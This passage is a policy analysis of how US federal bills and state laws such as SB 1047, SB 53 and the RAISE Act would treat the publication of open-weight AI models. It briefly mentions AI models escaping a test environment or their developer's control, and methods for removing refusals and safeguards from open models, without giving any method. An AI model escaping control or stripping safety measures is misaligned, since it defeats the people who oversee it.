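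This reasoning can be abused, because every country can excuse its own releases by pointing to another's. Comparing a model with what others have published also means relying on their judgement. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Those models became part of the baseline for everyone else. Anthropic accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

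Refusing to approve an American open model may even push users towards a less secure one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were much easier to manipulate than American ones. It proposes that American companies publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies would get some protection from antitrust law. Better safeguards would do little to stop a determined attacker, but they would help an ordinary business that uses the model as published.

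Defenders of openness want these effects counted together with the wider benefits of a release. NTIA defined marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. For an approval decision, the comparison would be:

net effect = marginal benefits − marginal risks

The benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, but acknowledge that specific evidence on open-weight AI is limited. Some benefits are also reductions in risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open weights reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because outside researchers can use them for safety work and the public learns what AI can do. It adds that open weights may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, and that this is probably harmful overall.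 An authority that considered only misuse would miss both effects.

### Which releases each standard would approve

The table assumes that each model has some ability that could contribute to serious harm. A harmless model should pass any of these standards, though a small developer might struggle to prove its model is harmless.

| Standard | Matches a published open model | Best open model yet, but months behind closed ones | Level with the best closed models |
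|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk over published open models; regulator must prove it | Approve | Usually approve | Refuse only if tests show a large increase |
| Capability no greater than that of closed models | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Total allowance for added risk | Approve | Approve until the allowance runs out | Probably refuse |
| Absolute risk limit | Refuse if over the limit | Refuse if over the limit | Most likely to be over the limit |
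| Developer must prove the risk is low | Often refuse | Usually refuse | Refuse |

Regulators would approve nearly every open release today if they compared open models only with the capabilities of closed ones, since open models trail by several months. If developers instead had to prove that their models were low risk, regulators would refuse most new open models near the frontier, because no current test can prove this.

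The standards would face a difficult case if a developer applied at the end of 2026 for permission to publish an open model as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026 those two models produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models followed 4 to 7 months later, one of similar ability would appear between August and November. But AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps, and Kimi K3 had not done so when tested.

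By then closed models would probably be ahead of the open model, so it might avoid the most intensive review, which Tse and colleagues recommend for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Yet it would be a large advance on anything people could previously run without supervision. An authority that compared it with the best published open model would see that advance and have good reason to refuse or delay the release until defenders had prepared.

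## How federal approval bills in the United States treat open models

No federal statute lets an American authority refuse or delay a release on those grounds. But members of Congress have proposed some form of federal control over AI releases every year since 2023. Some proposals would require approval before release, others would let the government stop a model it considers dangerous, and one would pause advanced AI development. Their sponsors rarely discuss open models, so the effects on open developers come mostly from the proposals' definitions, deadlines and penalties.

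The definition of "deploy" matters most. The three introduced bills examined most closely here, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, all define it broadly enough to include publishing a model's weights, so a developer who gives weights away could be covered without running a service. None of the three exempts universities or open developers.

### Approval before release

In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework that would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body before developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework didn't mention open models and set no compute threshold. Its example of a sophisticated model was GPT-4, which many open-weight models now outperform, so a literal reading today would cover far more open models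 than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would. The two senators had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in June 2023 to criticise the company for releasing its first LLaMA model with so few restrictions.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a full model bill in April 2024. It would have created an agency to sort AI systems by how much concern they raised, and developers would have needed a permit to train or deploy a high-concern system. Developers of narrow tools, such as fraud detection, could have used a short form to get an exemption. The exemption would not have covered a university training a large general-purpose model. The university would have needed a permit before training the model, and so before deciding whether to publish the weights.

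Also in April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that directly addressed open release. Developers of the largest models would need a licence before release, and the regulator could use licence tiers to control how widely a model spread. It could license low-risk models for open-source deployment and limit riskier ones to vetted customers or restricted public use. The framework would have forbidden some open releases while allowing companies to sell access to the same models. The phrase AI Frontiers quotes about licensing low-risk models seems to come from this framework.

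The four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that December. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill has no tiers. Anyone seeking to deploy a covered model would have to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results and written notice. The head of the office could then start a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would carry up to ten years in prison.

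The bill forbids people to deploy a model that the office has prohibited, but it doesn't require them to wait for the office's decision. A developer could send in its results, publish the weights the next day and receive a prohibition three months later, when it could no longer do much good. The Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation, and would presumably use that power to require a waiting period, which would make the bill work much like pre-approval. Without a waiting period, the government could stop closed models after release but not open ones, which is the reverse of what critics of licensing fear.

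The office would measure each model against a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create a threat without access to any covered model. The baseline would therefore include what people can do with search engines and smaller open models, but not with covered models already in circulation. This exclusion would keep the baseline from rising as more covered models are released, but the office could then prohibit a model that adds nothing to one already published.

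The bill also doesn't specify whether safeguards must survive modification, which would be a much harder test for an open model. The office could require this, because the bill calls for an evaluation that can examine both training data and weights.

The bill defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A student who fine-tuned one and posted the result would have to run the government's evaluation and notify the office, or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill states that new requirements should not bar new entrants, but that statement only expresses Congress's opinion and exempts nobody.

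Under the 2024 bill, a developer who knowingly uploaded a prohibited model would commit a crime, but downloading the model would not be an offence. Under the bill's definition of deployment, copying the files to another website would not be an offence either if the person had not trained or modified the model. AI Frontiers argued that proposals of this kind would criminalise uploading and even downloading open models, but its claim about downloading better fits a separate 2025 proposal against Chinese AI.

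If the office prohibited a model, its developer could ask for another review and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, with a limit of 90 days for each. Together with the first review, this could take about nine months. Leading open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than that, so an open model that won its appeal might already be out of date. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

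### Compulsory testing and federal charters

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different approach in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. The bill requires testing but not a licence, because a model would not have to pass the tests. The department would report the risks it found, and a developer that had complied could publish the weights however serious those risks were.

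The difference could disappear in practice, because the bill doesn't explain when a developer has participated enough to release a model and gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests. If officials decided that a developer was not in compliance until testing ended, they could delay a release by testing slowly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight power, but that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties would make it a de facto regulatory scheme and would certainly lead to active regulation. The bill's text gives that prediction some support. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan that includes recommended licensing requirements, and the programme would develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

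The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no lower amount for small offenders. The bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for use in commerce. A small group that published such a version without joining the programme would owe at least $1 million for the first day. A university might argue that its research model was not for use in commerce, but that argument would be weaker if it invited businesses to use the model. The bill does not specify how the department would test the thousands of modified versions that a popular open model can have. As of June 2026, PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as being in the Senate Commerce Committee.

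The broadest licensing proposal is Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework of October 2026. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government facility and receive federal approval. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and compared it with the conditions that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must meet.

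The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether the charter requirement would cover a non-profit such as the Allen Institute, a university laboratory that lets the public try its model, or a group of volunteers with no company. Chartered companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. Like any unqualified shutdown duty, this would prevent them from publishing weights unless the eventual bill limited it to copies the company controls.

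Other parts of the framework would affect open developers for reasons unrelated to openness. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and a chartered company could not operate in search or social media. Meta, Google and Nvidia have all published open-weight models, and each would probably have to divide its business or stop making models. AI Frontiers notes that perhaps only firms with lucrative side businesses will share frontier models without a direct financial return. Separating those businesses could therefore reduce open releases even if regulators approved every application. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill, so she could still change any of these provisions.

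### The FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties

The FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it in the US House of Representatives, does not require officials to approve models. It does list releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A company that first sold access to a model and later published its weights could have to publish a second report, either before the weights or at the same time. Large developers must also register and pay a fee before they develop or deploy a frontier model, but the bill does not let officials reject a proper filing.

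Several clauses suit open developers better than those in the 2024 and 2025 bills. The duty to secure weights applies only to "nonpublic" ones, so it ends when the weights are published. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company could give outside testers the weights before deciding whether to publish them. A developer below the revenue and spending tiers, such as a university consortium, would have only two regular duties, reporting on its models and reporting serious incidents, though penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

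The bill is less clear about how existing open models affect the assessment of a new one. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons help that is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people can get from a source other than a foundation model. If a published open model already explains a dangerous technique that appears nowhere else, the developer of a second model could argue that the explanation is now publicly available. An official could reply that the exclusion doesn't apply, because people can get the information only from a foundation model. The bill's sponsors should settle this, because it determines whether a developer can rely on a model's marginal risk over existing open models.

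The sponsors have said little about openness. Obernolte said in a statement that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (The Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Rep. Lori Trahan said the June discussion draft would meet the challenges of AI "without smothering American innovation" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The safety groups quoted in the Roll Call article objected to overriding state laws, not to the treatment of open weights.

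### What an emergency order could achieve

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

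An order issued before the weights are published could stop an open release completely. It could also forbid a company to publish the weights while still letting it sell access to the model, because the bill allows restrictions on "particular means or channels of access". The ban would be temporary and apply to one model, but the Secretary could keep renewing it for as long as the evidence supported a new finding.

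After publication, the order could reach far fewer people. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. American courts have long interpreted similar wording in injunctions to exclude people who act independently.

| Who has the weights | Could the order stop them? |
|---|---|
| The developer and its affiliates | Yes; they could have to take down their files and switch off their own service |
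| A platform hosting the developer's official files | Possibly, if it knew of the order and a court found that it was acting with the developer |
| An independent website with a copy | Probably not |
| A business or researcher running a downloaded copy | No, if they act independently |
| An independent developer who fine-tuned the model | Only through a separate order, and only if the law counts them as a frontier developer |
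| A user abroad | Not in practice |

The bill extends each order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. However, the Secretary can issue orders only against frontier developers, so an order covering a model would not bind someone who downloaded it but has not trained one. Someone who fine-tuned the model might count as a frontier developer if the law includes the compute used for the original training, but the Secretary would still have to identify each such person.

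Another problem is that the developer's report isn't due until the weights are released, so the Secretary could first learn of the danger when it was too late to prevent copying. This matters less for a closed model, which could still be shut down by order. The very largest developers must hire licensed evaluators, who would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, but other developers might have no such evaluator.

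Congress could require, say, 30 days' notice before anyone published the weights of a covered model. The Secretary would then have time to act, and closed developers would need no equivalent delay. The notice period could turn into de facto licensing. I think that risk is worth taking for the few models well ahead of existing open ones, because without notice the emergency power does little about open models.

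An order issued after publication would still have some value. Large hosting companies would probably remove the model, most businesses would stop using it, and defenders would know to prepare. But the criminals the order is supposed to stop could keep using the weights if they already had them.

The bill would also protect developers from improvised bans by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict models for other reasons under other laws, such as export controls.

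### Other proposals to stop dangerous models

Baker Botts reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A published model is also outside its developer's control, so the final wording should make clear that a deliberate release does not count as an escape. A judge would be a better safeguard against a hasty or political order, but could not recall copies any more easily. Baker Botts mentions no special rule for open weights.

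Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Companies would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. For an open developer, that duty could be more worrying than the power to block releases, because a court might decide that careful design includes anticipating what strangers will do with the weights. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

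The AI Kill Switch Act could affect open models more than either draft. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down the most advanced models. Whether the bill would forbid publishing the weights of covered models depends on whether that duty extends to every copy or only to those the developer runs.

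### A ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes the only proposal here that would stop both open and closed development. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Penalties include dissolving a company and up to 20 years in prison. The ban would apply to any "person or entity", and the summary doesn't mention open models or universities.

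The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Unlike the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, this one does not require the system to act autonomously for long periods. It also differs from the criteria that Crowell & Moring list, so neither summary reliably shows which models the ban would cover. The wording on easy modification is a particular problem for open developers because they cannot control what others do to the weights.

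A pause would stop development at closed companies too, so it would not immediately give them the advantage that critics of licensing expect. They could presumably keep selling their existing models, while foreign developers could keep publishing new ones. Closed companies could gain the advantage later if the agency's reviews included conditions that only closed models can meet. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a model whose weights were already public could not be destroyed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", though the sponsors' summary does not limit it to large companies.

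### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main condition | Effect on open release | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Licence | Silent; depends on licence conditions | Framework only |
| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Permit to train or deploy | Burdens; could forbid some | Model bill only |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, 2024 | Licence with tiers | Forbids release of riskier models | Replaced by the December 2024 bill |
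| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Evaluation and notice; office can prohibit | Burdens all; could forbid some | Lapsed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Participation in testing | Burdens | Not enacted |
| National AI Charter, 2026 | Charter; approval of high-risk systems | Silent, but the shutdown duty would forbid it for chartered companies | Framework only |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Published report; no approval | Burdens; an order could forbid a release temporarily | Not enacted; under revision |
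| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Ability to shut the model down | Forbids if the duty covers every copy | Not enacted |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, 2026 | Duty of care; government can block releases | Could forbid some | Under negotiation when reported in September |
| Anthropic draft, 2026 | Testing and reports; a judge can halt a model | Burdens; could forbid some | Private draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Ban and pause | Silent, but forbids new models during the pause | Not enacted |

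### The next Congress

All pending bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes for most AI legislation, because ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

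The FRONTIER Act has the broadest visible support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by Crowell & Moring's count. But the House referred it to two committees in July, and Trahan is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns open weights. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

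Other plans for the next Congress could affect open developers. Crowell & Moring reports that Rep. Ro Khanna intends to propose a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal process for testing and verifying models and a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on its wording, Warner's ban could cover both the tools criminals use to strip safeguards from open models and the methods the Apertus team used to remove refusals so that outside evaluators could test its model. If it covered those methods, safety researchers would need an exemption to keep using them.

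## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Congress has passed none of these bills, but the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Although it did not require a licence, critics said it would end the open release of powerful models, and lawmakers amended it at least nine times, partly in response. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no court interpreted it. Comparing the first and last versions still shows which of the critics' objections lawmakers could address through careful drafting.

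### The bill as introduced

The February 2024 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could reasonably rule out that its model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after others had modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have certified its conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology.

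A developer that could not make the safety determination could still train the model if it took precautions, including being able to shut the model down. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivative models on every computer in the possession "of a person", without specifying that the person had to be the developer. The shutdown requirement ended if tests after training supported a safety determination, so a developer could publish a model it had shown to be safe. A plain reading of the shutdown clause ruled out open release of any other covered model, even though the bill did not require official approval.

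Developers who trailed the leaders had an easier way to make the determination. They could do so if their model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had a determination. Open models usually trail closed ones, so this might have helped open developers considerably, but only while the leading closed models lacked hazardous capabilities.

The first version set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, however little compute the model itself used. This performance clause would probably have covered Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which slightly outscored GPT-5, and several other recent open-weight models.

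### What the amendments changed

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed nearly every clause that matters to open developers.

| Clause | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute; also fine-tuned versions that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations and over $10 million |
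| Before training | Safety determination, or precautions | Precautions and a written safety protocol for every covered model |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse, unless the model had a safety determination | Testing and reasonable care; no release if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Shutdown | All copies, with no limit to the developer's own | The training run and the copies the developer controls |
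| Fine-tuned versions | Original developer must guard against their misuse, however much others change them | Whoever does very large fine-tuning becomes the developer; otherwise the original developer must take reasonable care |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; perjury; deletion of weights | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat; also damages and court orders |
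| State body | Division that reviews certifications and issues guidance, binding on developers without a determination | Nine-member board that approves thresholds, audit rules and guidance, but not models |

The safety determination disappeared in stages. In early April the California Legislature protected developers who made a wrong determination in good faith, as long as they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. An open developer that had already published the weights could hardly have used this protection. Later that month the determination became a "limited duty exemption", and in the summer a committee of the California Assembly proposed eliminating it. Open developers no longer had to certify safety under penalty of perjury, but they also lost the clause that let them rely on a stronger model's safety determination.

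The new shutdown clause fully resolved the complaint that the bill required an impossible recall. The $100 million minimum would have exempted universities, nearly all start-ups, and cheap but capable models such as Kimi K2. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million minimum, which would have risen only with inflation. Developers would have had to "consider" official guidance but not follow it. One seat on the board would have been reserved for a member of the open-source community.

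The fine-tuning clause helped open developers less. It would have passed responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. That compute threshold is about four fifths of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. Fine-tuning rarely uses that much, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every modified version.

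The definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the cheap retraining that people use to remove safeguards. But a developer could not safely have relied on this gap, because the bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives and required developers to test for later modifications and courts to interpret it liberally.

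### The arguments against the final text

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was among the bill's best-known opponents. Fortune (2024) reported her view that the bill, though well intended, would harm American innovation, and noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. She also objected that a compulsory "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on open models, because somebody could disable what they had built. That was a fair reading of the bill as introduced, but the final version did not require developers to disable anyone else's copy.

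The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many AI start-ups, argued that the bill would burden small companies and that its thresholds were arbitrary. Wiener replied that the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). His description matches the direct duties in the final text, but start-ups could still have lost access to large open models if Meta had stopped publishing them.

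A group of professors and students at California universities had the same worry about academic research. They predicted that companies would release fewer open models, and they doubted that anyone knew how to do the risk assessments the bill required. The second concern was sound, because the final bill required developers to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications but did not require the state to issue guidance until January 2027. Developers would have had to choose their methods before learning whether a court found them adequate.

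The amendments never resolved Meta's objection that a company could not publish a model's weights without accepting an untenable legal risk for what other people did with them. The final bill prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. KQED reported that developers could be liable for models "they directly control", but that limit appears in the clauses on shutdown and on security and incident reports for derivatives, not in the prohibition on release.

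Three other provisions would have made this harder for open developers. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of others making similarly powerful models, including closed companies able to monitor their users. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users, so a developer could not have used its open licence to make downloaders responsible. Finally, the bill excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible, but only if the information was available from a source other than a covered model. A developer therefore could not have defended its release by showing that another open model above the threshold already gave the same help.

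Still, reasonable care is a much weaker standard than a guarantee that nobody will misuse the model. If a company had tested its model by training it to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found that it added little to what people could already do, the company would have had good evidence of reasonable care. If the same tests had shown that the modified model could guide a novice through making a weapon, publishing the weights would probably have been unlawful. In cases between these two, a developer could not have known beforehand what a jury would decide after a disaster.

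For a model that cost just over $100 million in compute, the maximum penalty was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Damages were uncapped and could include punitive damages. The state's attorney general could also ask a court to block a release before any harm occurred.

Wiener told KQED that the bill concerned harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid, and asked whether large models should be allowed to make them easier. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill in a public letter. They called it a bare minimum and pointed out that it created no licensing regime, needed no agency's permission for training or release, and relied on companies' own risk assessments. All three points are true of the final text. But Meta's complaint was about uncertainty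 over what a court might decide later, which the lack of a licence did not resolve. A licence might even have reduced that uncertainty, because the developer would have known before release whether the state objected, although the state could also have refused permission.

### The veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open models. He mainly objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he explicitly left open the possibility of a California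 law if Congress did not act.

thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the safeguards Newsom described mostly came down to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of much of the bill, but it leaves out the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, which was the part open developers feared most.

A law based on Newsom's reasons for the veto would not necessarily be one that open developers prefer. Regulating by use would place responsibility mainly on the hospital or bank using the model, so publishing weights would carry less legal risk. But if the state extended safety duties to smaller models that might be dangerous, the law could reach academic and open-weight developers whom SB 1047 did not cover. The veto therefore cannot be taken as an endorsement of the argument that the bill would have ended open release, even though opponents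 who made that argument got the result they wanted.

### Disclosure laws in three states

Newsom asked Li and other academics to study the risks of leading models. Their 2025 report favoured transparency and outside evaluation, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about each model when they release it and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments.

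SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the same report as opening a paid service. The law adds no duties specific to open models, and its security rules, like those in the FRONTIER Act, cover only unreleased weights. It imposes no general shutdown duty and doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that fails to publish its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but the state cannot block a release because it finds the framework too weak.

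New York's RAISE Act came closer to repeating SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta's complaint about SB 1047 would have applied to that clause too, although the act exempted academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the text much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Large developers will also have to file a statement with a new state office, which doesn't approve models.

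Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic, which at first disagreed about liability in Illinois, were backing opposing bills there on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability. Such a limit could have addressed Meta's complaint directly if it covered harm done with modified copies, but it would also have made it harder for victims to recover damages.

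The state instead enacted SB 315. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, an analysis by the start-up advocacy group Engine, describes the law as following the California and New York disclosure rules and adding mandatory outside audits from 2028. OpenAI, which had opposed similar efforts elsewhere, endorsed it. The annual audits mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety policy and made the required disclosures. An open developer could pass one as easily as a closed developer, as long as its policy didn't promise to monitor or recall copies it no longer controls.

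Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. It would not have required them to get approval either. It failed in 2026 after the White House told legislators it was "unfixable". The administration objected to a state regulating AI in this way, so the bill's failure provides little evidence about open models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror companies' existing practice became law. The main difference for open developers is that SB 1047 could have punished them for releasing a dangerous model, while the laws that passed can punish them for failing to disclose what they knew or do what they promised.

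### The dispute in Massachusetts

A Massachusetts proposal would go further than any of these laws. In July 2026 the state Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a large developer to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its own policies and the disclosure rules. Separately, independent evaluators with access to the developer's most capable models would assess its models at least every 120 days and publish the results.

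Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The amendment directs the attorney general to explore a licensing system for the evaluators, not for models. It contains no special rule for published weights.

Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to follow Illinois and warned that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. OpenAI's head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and reassembling it. Google also opposed the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The amendment does not require an evaluation before each release,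 so a delay would come from the work involved or from a company choosing to wait for the result.

Repeating the evaluations four months after an open-weight model's release might reveal a new danger in time to warn defenders. But the risk reports must cover every frontier model the developer "deploys externally". A closed developer can stop reporting on an old model by retiring it. The amendment doesn't specify whether an open developer can do so by taking down its own files while other people still run copies. If it can't, it would have to keep evaluating every model it releases indefinitely.

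The Massachusetts House and governor still had to agree to the rules. Negotiations could continue after the usual July deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*), but WAMC's *Mass. officials, pollster weigh how AI regulations will shape midterms* (2026) reported in mid-September that the state still had no broad AI regulation.

| State measure | Status | Extra duties for publishing weights | Approval needed |
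|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | None by name, but liability for modified copies is harder to control | No; a court could block a release |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; same report as for a closed release | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | None; similar to California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026; audits from 2028 | None apparent; follows California and New York | No |
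| Utah HB 286 | Failed, 2026 | None apparent | No |
| Massachusetts Senate amendment | Not law by mid-September 2026 | None by name; evaluations may continue for as long as copies circulate | No |

### Effects on open releases so far

These laws have had little opportunity to change what developers publish. SB 1047 never took effect. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away. Every open-weight model whose compute can be estimated from published figures also falls below 10²⁶ operations, so developers could release these models without filing a state report on them.

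Meta's delay of its largest open model and OpenAI's decision to publish one weaker than its best both came before Newsom signed SB 53, so they are poor evidence of its effect. Better evidence would be a developer's internal record that it held back a particular model because of a state law, or a change in behaviour just above the threshold but not just below it. Both would be hard to obtain. Even if SB 53 had no effect, that would show only that a disclosure law can leave open release unaffected, and would provide little evidence about a law with SB 1047's liability rule.

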